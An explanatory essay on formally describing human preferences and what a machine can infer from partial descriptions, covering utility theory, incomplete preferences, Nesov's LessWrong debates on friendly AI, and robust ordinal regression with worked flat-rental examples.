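# Using machine inference to work out what follows from partial knowledge of human wants

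## What is a formal description of someone's wants?

A formal description of a person's wants is a set of precise statements about which outcomes the person ranks above which others, in a form that a computer can calculate with. Each ranking of one outcome over another is called a preference. Preferences became central to economics in the early twentieth century, after Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that economists should therefore confine themselves to comparisons. Philosophers later developed a logic of preferences, and the first complete systems came from Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963 (*Preferences*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). Computer scientists took up the subject for practical reasons. *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence* (Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani, 2014) points out that recommender systems,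 personal assistants and autonomous machines such as Mars rovers all face choices and need some model of which option is better.

Precise statements have consequences. From a short list of rankings a machine can derive others that the person never wrote down and might never have had time to reach. The difficulty is that nobody possesses the whole list for any actual person, so how far the derivation can go depends on what the list lacks and why. (There is also a prior doubt, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, press at length, about whether preferences represent human values adequately in the first place.)

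### Choices, statements, preferences and reflection

"What someone wants" can mean at least four things: their choice, their statement, their preference, or what they would want after reflection. For example, an invented tenant, Ruth, is deciding between flats in Mill Lane, Canal Street and Station Road. She signs the lease for Station Road, but she has told the letting agent that she wants to live centrally, and she would rather live in Mill Lane than in Station Road. If she had slept a night in each flat and gone through the bills, she might have put Canal Street first.

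All four can be true of her at once. She may have signed for Station Road only because she wrongly believed that somebody else had taken Mill Lane. A choice depends on both what a person prefers and what she believes about her options, and an observer who sees only the signature cannot separate the two. Some of these differences have usual names. The AI Safety Book's *Preferences* defines stated preferences as those people express, revealed preferences as those an observer infers from choices, and idealized preferences as those a person would hold with perfect information and judgment.

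In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to any mental state, and some economists still read the theory that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. The second view seems better for inference, because a machine that took Ruth's signature as the whole truth about what she wants would build her mistake about Mill Lane into everything it concluded afterwards.

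Asking Ruth helps but does not settle the matter. We can treat her answer as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind, or as one more piece of behaviour, like the signature. As for reflection, the philosopher Richard Arneson defined a person's "ideally considered" preferences as those she would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work these out from her present preferences and circumstances.

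### Relations and numbers

A preference relation is the collection of a person's pairwise rankings over a fixed set of options. Logicians usually start from "at least as good as" and use it to define strict preference and indifference. Ruth strictly prefers Mill Lane to Canal Street if she finds Mill Lane at least as good as Canal Street but not the reverse. She is indifferent if she finds each at least as good as the other. Three flats give three pairs to rank, and in one possible relation Ruth prefers Mill Lane to Canal Street, Canal Street to Station Road, and Mill Lane to Station Road.

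Transitivity requires that if Ruth prefers Mill Lane to Canal Street and Canal Street to Station Road, she also prefers Mill Lane to Station Road. The standard argument for it concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She enters a shop with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has A again and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that she will keep paying however many trades she has already made, which a critic can dispute.

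A harder case for transitivity involves 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. A drinker who cannot taste one grain will find any two neighbouring cups equally good, but she clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. A machine that chained her 999 indifferences would wrongly conclude that she finds the first and last cups equally good. Many theorists still regard transitivity as a requirement of rationality. For inference, however, chaining is an assumption about the person, and small errors in it can add up.

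Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. If Ruth prefers Mill Lane to both other flats but has no ranking between Canal Street and Station Road, her preferences are incomplete. Having no ranking differs from being indifferent, and a small improvement to one option can reveal the difference. If Ruth were exactly indifferent between Canal Street and Station Road, a £10 cut in the Canal Street rent, which she would welcome, would make her prefer Canal Street. If the cut leaves her as undecided as before, she was not indifferent.

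Both conditions occur. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 laboratory subjects pick more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods, so that they could express ties. Most came close to textbook utility maximizers, with at least one non-trivial indifference and typically more than three. However, consumer goods are fairly easy to compare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, completeness is plausible for a set of investment portfolios but doubtful when the choice is between making two more people literate and letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Many theorists hold that rationality does not require completeness. A weaker requirement, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that one could fill in the missing preferences without breaking transitivity.

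A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The numbers 3, 2, 1 represent the ranking Mill Lane, Canal Street, Station Road, and so do 100, 2, 1, because only their order matters. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive.

When someone's preferences are incomplete, or the record of them is, one works with many utility functions at once. A compatible utility function is one that agrees with every recorded preference. For example, three flats can be ranked in thirteen ways if ties are allowed. Five of these rankings agree with "Mill Lane over Canal Street", and three of those five also agree with "Mill Lane over Station Road". All three put Mill Lane first, but they differ on whether Canal Street ranks above, below or level with Station Road. No utility function is compatible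 with the stamp collector's cycle.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences among lotteries are complete and transitive, and satisfy two further conditions (continuity and independence), each prize can be assigned a utility so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The differences between utilities then also carry information. For example, if someone is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

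### Deducing and guessing

A machine can extend a description by deduction or by guessing from a pattern, and the results look alike. Suppose the agent has recorded that Ruth prefers Mill Lane to Canal Street and Canal Street to Station Road. If those entries are true and her preferences are transitive, she must prefer Mill Lane to Station Road. Now suppose the agent has recorded that she cycles to work, and most of the agency's clients who cycle have wanted a ground-floor flat. The machine may guess that Ruth wants one too. The guess may be a good one, but it can be wrong even if every entry in the file is correct.

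Logicians distinguish the two kinds of inference by whether new information can overturn the conclusion. From "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" it follows that Socrates is mortal, and no further premise can change that. Pigozzi and colleagues contrast this with expecting a Swede named Björn to be tall and blond. The expectation is reasonable, but one gives it up on seeing that he is short and dark. The guess about Ruth's ground-floor flat fails in the same way once the agent learns that she keeps her bicycle at the office.

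Deduction also has a weakness, because it carries over any errors in the entries it starts from. If Ruth never preferred Canal Street to Station Road, or has since changed her mind, the conclusion about Mill Lane loses its support, even if the reasoning was valid. Deduction also adds no information about her beyond what the entries already imply.

### Three reasons for a blank

Ruth's ranking of Mill Lane above Canal Street and Station Road was enough while Mill Lane was available. Then another tenant took it, and the agent's file had no entry comparing the other two. The entry could be missing for three different reasons.

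Ruth may have a preference that isn't in the file. Suppose the Canal Street flat is above a bar that closes at two in the morning. Ruth sleeps badly and would much rather live in Station Road, but the agent didn't ask about noise and she didn't think to mention it. This preference can't be inferred from the file, because nothing in the file bears on it.

The file may instead already contain the answer, without anyone having worked it out. On her first visit Ruth said that among two-bedroom flats within half an hour of her office, she prefers whichever costs less per month in total. Both flats qualify. Canal Street costs £900 in rent, £95 in travel and £110 in heating, which makes £1,105. Station Road costs £980 in rent, nothing in travel and £70 in heating, which makes £1,050. By her rule she prefers Station Road, which is £55 cheaper, although its rent is higher and she has looked only at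 the rents. A machine can work this out by adding up the costs, without any more facts about her.

The last possibility is that Ruth has no settled preference to record. Canal Street has a garden, Station Road is five minutes from her sister, and after thinking about it for a week she hasn't ranked either above the other. Taking ten pounds off the rent of one doesn't change that.

A partial description is a formal statement of some of a person's preferences that leaves others unstated. Every description of an actual person is partial in this sense. An unrecorded want and an unworked consequence are both gaps in the file. An unsettled want means that Ruth's preferences are themselves incomplete, and they would remain so even if the agent knew everything about her. The file shows the same blank in every case. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) gives two reasons for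 using models with blanks in them: the individual may lack a clear preference, or the modeller may have too little information to fix a precise one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete preferences by whether they can be resolved in exactly one way, in several ways or not at all. There is only one resolution when the gap comes from a lack of knowledge or reflection, and observation, introspection or logical inference would uncover a complete ranking. Introspection would settle the example of the bar in this way, and arithmetic would settle the heating bills. When several resolutions are possible, the person could extend her ranking in more than one way, and which way she will choose is undetermined. Ruth might choose the garden after a sunny weekend or her sister after a lonely one, and neither choice would be a mistake. Some gaps may have no resolution, most naturally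 because the advantages of each option can't be compared on a common basis. The entry's example is a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

If Ruth already has a ranking, a machine can hope to discover it. If her wants could be resolved in several ways, what the machine reports will depend partly on when and how it asks. If they can't be resolved at all, the machine can at most decide for her, which is different from telling her what she wants.

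It is hard to establish how common unsettled wants are. *Reasons and Means* cites 1988 work by Amos Tversky and others, which found systematic differences between two ways of eliciting preferences, called choice and matching. In choice, people pick one of two options, while in matching they supply the value that would make the two equal. Redescribing the same alternatives also shifts preferences. The paper takes such reversals as a sign that people lack a clear, intuitive preference for some pairs. That reading is plausible, and some psychologists go further, holding that people construct their overall preferences when asked. But a reversal would also occur if people had a settled preference and one of the two procedures measured it badly.

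### Four stages, with inference last

Luke Muehlhauser, in *A brief tutorial on preferences in AI*, divides the work into four steps, and LessWrong's *Preference* lists them in the same order. Acquisition means gathering the raw material, by asking questions or by learning from a record of past preferences. Modelling means deciding what kind of relation the material supports, including whether to assume transitivity and whether a given pair shows strict preference, indifference or incomparability. Representation means putting the model into a compact notation, which is necessary because even ten yes-or-no features distinguish 1,024 possible flats, too many for anyone to rank one by one. Reasoning then derives new rankings. Other authors divide the work a little differently (Brafman and Domshlak, in *Preference Handling*, use representation, reasoning and elicitation), but in every version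 reasoning can only use what the other stages supply.

An error made early therefore carries through to the conclusions. Suppose Ruth says, "I prefer a flat with a balcony." Like most people who say such things, she means all else being equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) devotes a whole section to this qualification, but the agent's form has no field for it and stores a plain rule: flats with balconies rank above flats without. From that rule a machine correctly deduces that Ruth prefers a damp flat with a balcony at £1,400 a month to a dry one without at £900. A faster machine would reach the same absurd conclusion sooner. Reading every blank as indifference causes a similar error at the modelling stage. It records that Ruth does not mind something when nobody asked her about it, so the machine ignores the bar in Canal Street.

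## Why might a machine work out the consequences better than the person?

Ruth's rule about monthly cost put Station Road £55 ahead of Canal Street before anybody had added up the bills. She did not know this, although the rule was her own and she could have done the sum on the back of an envelope. The case for giving such work to a machine generalises from examples like hers:

1. A person's wants, together with the facts about her options, can settle which option she prefers even if nobody knows the answer, herself included.
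2. People have little time, memory or patience for inference, so they leave most of these answers unworked.
3. A machine that has the same description of her wants can carry the inference further than she can.
4. Therefore a machine can find preferences that are the person's own but unknown to her.

The conclusion depends on two assumptions that the premises don't state, that the description is true of the person and that whatever follows from her wants counts as something she wants. If Ruth looked at the £55 and took Canal Street anyway, it would be unclear whether she had made a mistake or the rule had never stated her wants correctly.

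### The advice taker

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a program of this general kind, called the advice taker, in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). Users would tell it things in a formal language, and it would deduce the consequences. In McCarthy's example, a man is sitting at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The program is told that the desk and the car are at home, that the home and the airport are in the same county, and that a person can walk anywhere within the home and drive anywhere within the county. The man's want is another premise. From these premises, the program should deduce that he should walk to the car and then drive to the airport.

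Anyone could work that out in a second, so the example shows the form of the inference but no advantage for the machine. McCarthy's stated aim was to make programs that learn from experience as well as people do, and he did not claim that the program would know people's wants better than they did. When he presented the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that the conclusion did not seriously follow from the premises, since a taxi might be cheaper or the man might decide to cancel his flight. Making the program faster would not resolve this objection, because it concerns what the description leaves out.

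### Why people stop early

A machine has the advantage when working out the consequences takes a lot of calculation. Herbert Simon wrote about people's limits in this respect in 1955. Economists then commonly assumed that an agent knew all its options, foresaw their consequences perfectly and could solve whatever optimisation problem identified the best one. Simon wanted a theory of rational behaviour that fitted the information and computing power "actually possessed by organisms", and he later named the idea bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that most formal models of decision still assume logical omniscience, meaning that the decision maker already knows everything that follows from her commitments. Such a person could learn nothing about her own wants from a machine.

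The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 how odd the assumption is. To comply fully with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage therefore thought that some departures from the theory were laudable, and he doubted that anyone could include this cost in the theory without paradox.

So it is often sensible for a person to leave a consequence unworked. Ruth can save £55 a month with ten minutes' work on two sets of bills. But suppose the agency has 400 flats that meet her conditions, and each takes her three minutes. The full comparison would take twenty hours, and she would reasonably give up after a dozen or so. Her rule still determines how the rest rank, and a spreadsheet can finish the job in under a second. It adds no knowledge about flats, but it makes the inference quick enough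 to be worth doing.

### Exactly specified and still unknown

Vladimir Nesov made a far more ambitious version of the argument in 2009 and 2010, in comments on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. He was writing about "friendly AI", a hypothetical machine that would be much more capable than people and would act on human preferences. He used "preference" to mean everything a person would want on reflection with unlimited computing power, whether or not she currently believes she wants it.

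In the discussion under *The utility curve of the human population*, a LessWrong post about how to value human lives, Nesov compared moving morality from brains into tools with moving arithmetic from brains into calculators. A person with a calculator is more likely to get the correct answer and can also tackle questions that are orders of magnitude harder. Nesov allowed that the tools might not be good enough yet, and wrote that one should go with intuition as long as it gives the better answer.

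Elsewhere he argued that an agent can have a completely specified and unchanging preference and still never know everything about it. He compared this to a computer program, whose source code fixes whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Someone can run the program for as long as they like, without changing a line, and still not know which it will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method gives the right answer for every program.

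For example, a short program can check the even numbers from four upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop, because mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists. A mathematician might want her estate to go to a university if the conjecture is true and to a hospital if it is false. Even if she stated this exactly and never changed her mind, nobody today could work out which of the two should get the money, although her wish determines the answer.

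The analogy shows that a want can be exact and still unknown, but not that ordinary human wants have this structure. One participant pointed out that a designer could choose a preference system simple enough to escape the halting problem. Nesov thought that human preferences had "every chance" of being too powerful for that, but he did not prove it. Turing's result supports the first premise, but it limits machines as much as people, so no machine could work out every consequence of every possible preference.

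### Ranking whole strategies

Stating a preference exactly requires deciding what it ranks. Nesov proposed "syntactic preference," which ranks an agent's possible strategies. The agent is a program on an ordinary computer, and a strategy specifies what the program outputs for every possible input. Strategies are well-defined mathematical objects, so one can rank them without first settling what the outside world consists of. Nesov saw this as the main attraction, because wants described in terms of particular things in the world may stop making sense if people are wrong about what the world contains.

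Even a very simple program has an enormous number of possible strategies. Suppose a program receives ten yes-or-no observations and then gives one yes-or-no answer. There are 1,024 possible sequences of observations, and a strategy has to supply an answer for each, so there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible strategies, a number with 309 digits. Nesov concluded that the strategies one would need to compare are too big for a human to comprehend. In his view, an English question about consequences is always a simplification that loses some of what one meant to ask about.

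A machine could not go through 2<sup>1,024</sup> strategies one at a time either, so it would need some structure to exploit. If the right answer to one sequence of observations never depends on the answers to the others, 1,024 separate comparisons are enough, and a laptop can do those. If every answer depends on all the others, the machine can do little better than the person. The third premise therefore relies on human wants having a manageable structure, and Nesov's comments do not show that they do.

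### An exact definition first

Nesov also insisted that nobody should build such a machine without an exact and complete definition of preference. The only uncertainty left would then be logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a known definition implies. For example, someone can know the definition of π but not its trillionth digit, because she hasn't computed it.

Nobody has a full description of any actual person's wants, but the definition Nesov asked for could instead specify a process of discovery that determines the preference. The builders would not have to run this process themselves. (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have made similar proposals.) Nesov advised designers to be lazy and, where possible, hand over to the machine any problem that people would want solved.

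In a post of 2010 he sketched how a program could act on such a definition:

- The program has a formal definition of its own action and a separate formal definition of utility.
- It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the action is X, the utility is U".
- At some point it has to stop searching. It then performs the action for which it has proved the highest utility.

Ruth's cost rule lets us set the utility of a flat at minus its monthly cost. The program proves that choosing Canal Street gives −1,105 and choosing Station Road gives −1,050, so it chooses Station Road. Suppose the agency also has a flat in Dock Road that meets all her conditions and costs £1,020 in total, but the program runs out of time before it proves anything about that flat. It still chooses Station Road, and Ruth pays £30 a month more than she needed to. The description was complete and every proof was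 valid, so the mistake comes purely from a lack of computation.

This separates the two problems cleanly, but the definition now has to supply all the missing knowledge about the person. If the builders specify the wrong process, the machine will work out the consequences of wants that aren't the person's, however well it reasons. Nesov had no method for specifying the right one. He thought human values were too complex for people to write out their preferences by hand, and he hoped for an algorithm that would extract those preferences from human minds. He thought observing behaviour might not be enough, because many different programs can produce the same behaviour, and one might have to look at how a person arrives at it.

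Another participant asked for at least an outline of such an analysis. Nesov answered that he had some ideas, "though too vague to usefully share". The participant also doubted the premise about writing by hand, arguing that human preferences may contain a great deal of information, but this doesn't show that extracting them automatically is best. Someone with complicated wants might happily trade all of them for one simple thing, and a builder could then program in only that. Nesov replied that nobody could tell whether a simplified definition was any good without already having a moral instrument more precise than a human being. That seems right, but it is equally hard to tell whether an automatic extraction has gone well.

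### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai, another regular contributor to the forum, asked how building this machine would make people better off. If it shares our preferences exactly, and we don't know what our preferences are, it seems that the machine wouldn't know them either. He pictured a machine that contains exact simulations of people, who would have to build another such machine to work out what they want, and so on without end.

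Nesov answered that the machine would look for the best strategy according to people's preference, rather than do what they do, and that it could find better strategies than they can. He agreed that a copy of a person would be fairly pointless. In the thread on population, he had already granted that one could in principle build an artefact that runs on a gigantic utility function and behaves just like a human being, but he called this claim trivial and useless because the artefact would be a surrogate, not an improvement. For example, a copy of Ruth would look at the rents and pick Canal Street, as she would, whereas a machine with her rule would add up the costs.

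That answers Dai if somebody can separate Ruth's rule from her habit of looking only at the rents. In the flat example she stated the rule aloud, so separating them takes no extra work. Separating all of a person's rules from their habits is the extraction problem again.

In the rest of his reply, Nesov wrote that the benefit would lie in fixing the preference so that it stops drifting, and in having a capable agent to protect it from rivals with other aims. He did not promise better answers, because there would always be "loads of logical uncertainty" about the preference, and working it out would take the rest of eternity. Not everyone would call fixing a preference a benefit. A critic in a related exchange observed that people often change their preferences in response to argument and experience, and even look for experiences that will change them. Nesov held that the definition of a person's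 preference can include whatever she wants, including what she wants under various conditions. This is consistent, but it makes the definition even harder to write, since its writer must anticipate which future changes of mind the person would welcome.

### Are whims all there is?

The deepest objection is that there may be nothing exact to define. Nesov's opponent in the discussion of *The utility curve of the human population* described an actual human's preferences as a graph, with situations as the points and preferences as arrows between them. Some arrows are missing and some run in circles. Any procedure that turns this graph into a complete and consistent ranking must change it somewhere, and different procedures will destroy different parts of it. The opponent saw no reason to think that any one procedure was the correct one.

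Suppose Ruth is choosing a flat. On Monday she says she prefers Mill Lane to Canal Street, on Tuesday Canal Street to Station Road, and on Wednesday Station Road to Mill Lane. Deleting any one of these answers removes the circle, but the flat that comes first depends on which answer is deleted. Mill Lane comes first without Wednesday's answer, Canal Street without Monday's, and Station Road without Tuesday's.

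Nesov replied that his opponent was equating preference with choice, which is prone to whim. The opponent answered, "Whims are all we can observe," and added that they disagreed about whether there is a single standard way to regularise whims into something coherent.

Nesov then compared a person's answers to a noisy signal. People make mistakes, and simplified questions add more, but that does not mean the mistakes are part of the person's preferences. He wrote that if he realised he had made an error, he would prefer that nobody treat his answer as correct by definition. When we ask about someone's preferences, we want the correct answers, which may differ from the ones she gives. Some may even be answers to questions too large for anyone to ask her.

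His opponent asked how one could tell signal from noise even in principle, and whether Nesov also believed in an ideal market price that real trading distorts. Nesov said he did not understand market prices well enough to judge the comparison. But it is a good one, because many people would say that a price is whatever buyers and sellers agree on, and that no truer price exists. If wants are like that, a machine has nothing to discover beyond the whims, and the first premise fails wherever the whims conflict.

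The evidence for circular preferences is weaker than the opponent assumed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers long thought violations of transitivity were common, but later reassessments found that experiments often failed to separate inconsistency at one moment from change over time. Ruth gave her three answers on three different days, so she may have changed her mind on Wednesday, in which case her preferences were never circular. This helps Nesov's case a little, but it doesn't settle which day's preferences the machine should serve.

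The calculator comparison has the same gap. We can call an answer in arithmetic wrong because the standard does not depend on the person answering. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we still have to presume that the person meant to add the numbers and not, say, to write them side by side. Someone who gets 75 from 7 and 5 has either added wrongly or joined the digits correctly. With wants, we can't presume what the person was trying to do, because that is what we are trying to find out.

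Human errors are also systematic, which makes them harder to correct for than random noise. The LessWrong post *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* argues that if people were rational plus a bit of noise, there would be ways to deal with the noise, but their departures from rationality have a structure that needs explaining. Ruth's habit of looking only at rents is structured in this sense. If asked twenty times which flat is cheaper, she will say Canal Street every time, and averaging her answers would only make an observer more confident in the wrong answer.

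Neither side proved its case. Nesov did not show that a correct answer lies behind every set of conflicting ones, and he admitted that making the idea of a correct answer precise was a big part of the problem. His opponent showed that whims conflict and that any way of resolving those conflicts is arbitrary if one has only the whims to go on. But people recognise some of their answers as mistakes, often unprompted, which is hard to explain if every whim is equally authoritative.

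The two cases seem better treated separately. Ruth has accepted a rule about cost and got the sum wrong, so it is clear what "error" means here, and she would probably thank the machine for correcting her. But she has accepted no rule for weighing the garden against her sister, so the idea that she has missed a correct answer is so far only a hypothesis.

### What the evidence from mathematics supports

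In 1959, and even in 2010, the claim that machines could carry an inference much further than people was mostly a promise, at least for inference that calls for ingenuity. In mathematics, it is now much closer to being true. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school pupils try to solve six problems with full proofs. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's six problems, which was enough for a silver medal, though one solution took three days. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six new problems within the contest's time limit, and the contest's coordinators graded its answers at gold-medal level. Given precise premises, AI systems can now reach conclusions that most people could not.

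This supports the third premise for cases where the description is already complete. An olympiad problem contains everything needed to solve it, apart from standard mathematics. Ruth's file has no entry about the bar in Canal Street, and mathematical skill can't supply that missing information.

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, so a reader who does not trust AlphaProof can run the checker. She still has to trust that the people who translated the problem into Lean stated it correctly. Gemini Deep Think wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so human graders had to check them.

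Human experts make mistakes here too. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee's questions exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed the following year. Other mathematicians could find the mistake because they could check the proof step by step.

Some claims about wants can be checked in the same way. Anyone can check that Station Road costs £55 a month less, and a computer could verify the step from Ruth's rule to the conclusion that she prefers it, but no proof checker can verify that the rule is true of Ruth. A mathematician who rejects a proof has to point to a faulty line, whereas Ruth may reject the conclusion because she has discovered that she cares about something else. If a machine derived, in more steps than she could follow, that she would rather leave the city, she could neither confirm nor refute the claim by introspection.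 She could try living in the country for a year, but by then she might have come to like it for reasons she did not have when the machine made its claim.

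## What can be deduced from a partial description?

Ruth's rule about monthly cost ranked every flat that met her conditions. People usually give an agent much less information, perhaps a few comparisons and a rough idea of what matters most. Many utility functions then fit what they have said, and without guessing, a machine can rank two options only if all of these functions agree on their order.

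One option is necessarily preferred to another if every utility function compatible with the partial description gives it at least as high a number, and possibly preferred if at least one of them does. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) takes both definitions from 2008 work by Greco and colleagues. Necessary preference is the same idea as logical consequence, where a conclusion follows if it holds in every situation in which the premises hold. Here the situations are the utility functions that the person might have.

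If someone's statements contradict each other, no utility function is compatible with them. Any ranking then holds "in every compatible utility function", because there are none in which it fails. A machine that applied the definition could conclude both that Mill Lane is better than Canal Street and that Canal Street is better than Mill Lane, so it has to check first that at least one compatible function exists.

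### Three flats and three weights

Suppose another client of the agency, Daniel, is choosing between flats A, B and C. The agent scores each flat out of ten for rent, commute and size. Higher scores are better, so a high score for rent means a low rent. A scores 8, 5 and 4; B scores 6, 6 and 5; and C scores 4, 7 and 9.

The agent assumes that Daniel's utility for a flat is a weighted average of its three scores, with weights that add up to 1. Daniel can't say what his weights are, but he says that rent counts at least as much as commute, and commute at least as much as size.

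Infinitely many sets of weights fit this, but the agent needs to check only three, the corners of the permitted region:

| Weights on rent, commute and size | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5.67 | 5.67 | 6.67 |

Three sets of weights are enough because every other permitted set is a blend of them. For example, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 20% of the top row, 20% of the middle row and 60% of the bottom row. One flat's lead over another blends in the same proportions, so a flat that scores at least as high as another under all three sets does so under every permitted set.

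A leads B by 2 points in the first case and by half a point in the second, and the two tie in the third. A is therefore necessarily at least as good as B, and they tie only if Daniel weights all three criteria exactly equally. The agent can cross B off the list, although Daniel has never compared the two flats. He might well have missed this himself, because B scores better on two of the three criteria.

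The choice between A and C remains open because Daniel's statements allow either to come out ahead. A leads by 4 points if only rent matters, but C leads by 1 point if everything matters equally. If he doubts this, the agent can show him one set of weights that favours A and another that favours C. *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) develops this way of presenting results. In its example comparing ten countries, three well-chosen utility functions were enough to show all the necessary preferences and all the open pairs.

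Some methods don't show when a person's statements leave the choice open. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2015) discusses an established method called UTA, which arbitrarily picks one utility function compatible with those statements and ignores the rest. Such a method might recommend A or C to Daniel depending on which weights it picked, and he would have no way of knowing that his statements hadn't decided between them.

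With twenty criteria and a long list of statements, checking corners by hand becomes impractical. A computer can instead solve a linear program, a standard calculation that finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. To test whether A is necessarily at least as good as B, the computer finds the smallest lead A can have over B under any compatible utility function. If that lead is zero or more, the preference is necessary. If it is negative, the computer has also found a utility function that puts B ahead.

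### Choosing while the ranking is open

Daniel may have to sign a lease before anyone learns more about his weights. One cautious approach is to calculate each option's maximum regret, which is the most utility he could lose by choosing it instead of the best alternative, over all compatible utility functions.

- If Daniel takes A, the worst case is that all three criteria matter equally. C would then have been 1 point better.
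- If he takes B, the worst case is that only rent matters. A would then have been 2 points better.
- If he takes C, the worst case is again that only rent matters, and A would have been 4 points better.

Checking the corners is enough here too, because a flat's regret at a blend of corners can't be higher than its regret at the worst of them. The maximum regrets are therefore 1, 2 and 4, so the cautious choice is A.

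This shows that Daniel loses at most 1 point if A is a mistake, not that he prefers A to C. The rule also doesn't account for how likely each set of weights is. If the agent has good reason to think that Daniel cares about all three criteria almost equally, she should probably show him C, whatever the maximum regrets are. She could instead assign probabilities to the weights. If she treated every permitted set as equally likely, A would beat C with probability 9/10. But nothing Daniel said supports that assumption, so the 9/10 is partly a guess about him.

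Suppose he now adds that rent has at least half the total weight. This rules out equal weights, and the third corner moves to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A scores 6.25 there, B 5.75 and C 6. A is now ahead at all three corners, so it is certainly the best flat for him and its maximum regret is zero. We still don't know whether B or C is better for him, but he doesn't need that comparison to choose.

He has also told the agent slightly more than she needed. Any weight on rent above 7/15 (about 47%) would have put A first. An agent who asked for his exact weights would have wasted his time, although working out which question is worth asking is itself a problem.

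### A conclusion that is harder to see

A person could work out the answer in the flat example by hand in a few minutes. Necessary preferences can also depend on several statements at once, in ways that are easy to miss. Belahcene and colleagues use the example of renting an office. Office X has a 45-minute commute and no gym, measures 450 square metres and costs 5,000. Office Y has a 15-minute commute and a gym, measures 180 square metres and costs 12,500.

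The client hasn't compared X with Y. She has compared some simpler imaginary offices, in which the commute is 15 or 50 minutes, the size is 400 or 200 square metres, the cost is 5,000 or 12,000, and there either is or isn't a gym. If her utility is a sum of separate values for the four criteria, her answers amount to three statements:

1. The short commute and the large size together are worth at least as much as the gym and the low cost together.
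2. The low cost is worth at least as much as the gym and the large size together.
3. The gym and the large size together are worth at least as much as the short commute.

Statements 2 and 3 imply that the low cost is worth at least as much as the short commute. Statement 1 can then hold only if the large size is worth at least as much as the gym. X has the low cost and the large size, while Y has the short commute and the gym, so X must be at least as good as Y, although none of her three answers looks much like this conclusion.

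The real offices don't quite match the imaginary ones, so Belahcene and colleagues round every figure to the disadvantage of the office they are trying to prove better. They treat X's 45-minute commute as 50 minutes, and Y's 180 square metres as 200. If X is still better, it would also be better on the true figures. This doesn't always work. If Y had a ten-minute commute, they could conclude nothing, because the client's answers put no limit on how much the last five minutes might be worth to her.

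The same reasoning gives an explanation that she can check. It starts with an office like X and raises the cost to 12,000 in exchange for the short commute, which by her own answers makes the office no better. It then shrinks the office to 200 square metres in exchange for a gym, which again makes it no better. The result is at least as good as Y. Each step changes only two things, so she can ask herself whether she agrees with it. Belahcene and colleagues prove that the length of such explanations is limited when each criterion has only two levels, but not in general. A machine may therefore reach correct conclusions that it can't explain to her in a few steps.

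### Other things being equal

People often describe their wants without using scores or weights. Ruth's remark about balconies was an example, and the agent's form was wrong because it left out the qualification "other things being equal".

Von Wright built this qualification into his logic of preference through a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls amplification. If someone prefers p to q, and r is a feature not mentioned in that preference, then she also prefers p with r to q with r, and p without r to q without r. For Ruth, this means that a damp flat with a balcony is better than a damp flat without one, and likewise for dry flats. The principle doesn't determine how a damp flat with a balcony compares with a dry flat without one.

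In 1994 the computer scientists Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman proposed another way to make the idea of preferring something "other things equal" precise. They sorted possible outcomes into classes whose members are alike in every respect that matters in the context. A preference "other things equal" then ranks outcomes only within a class.

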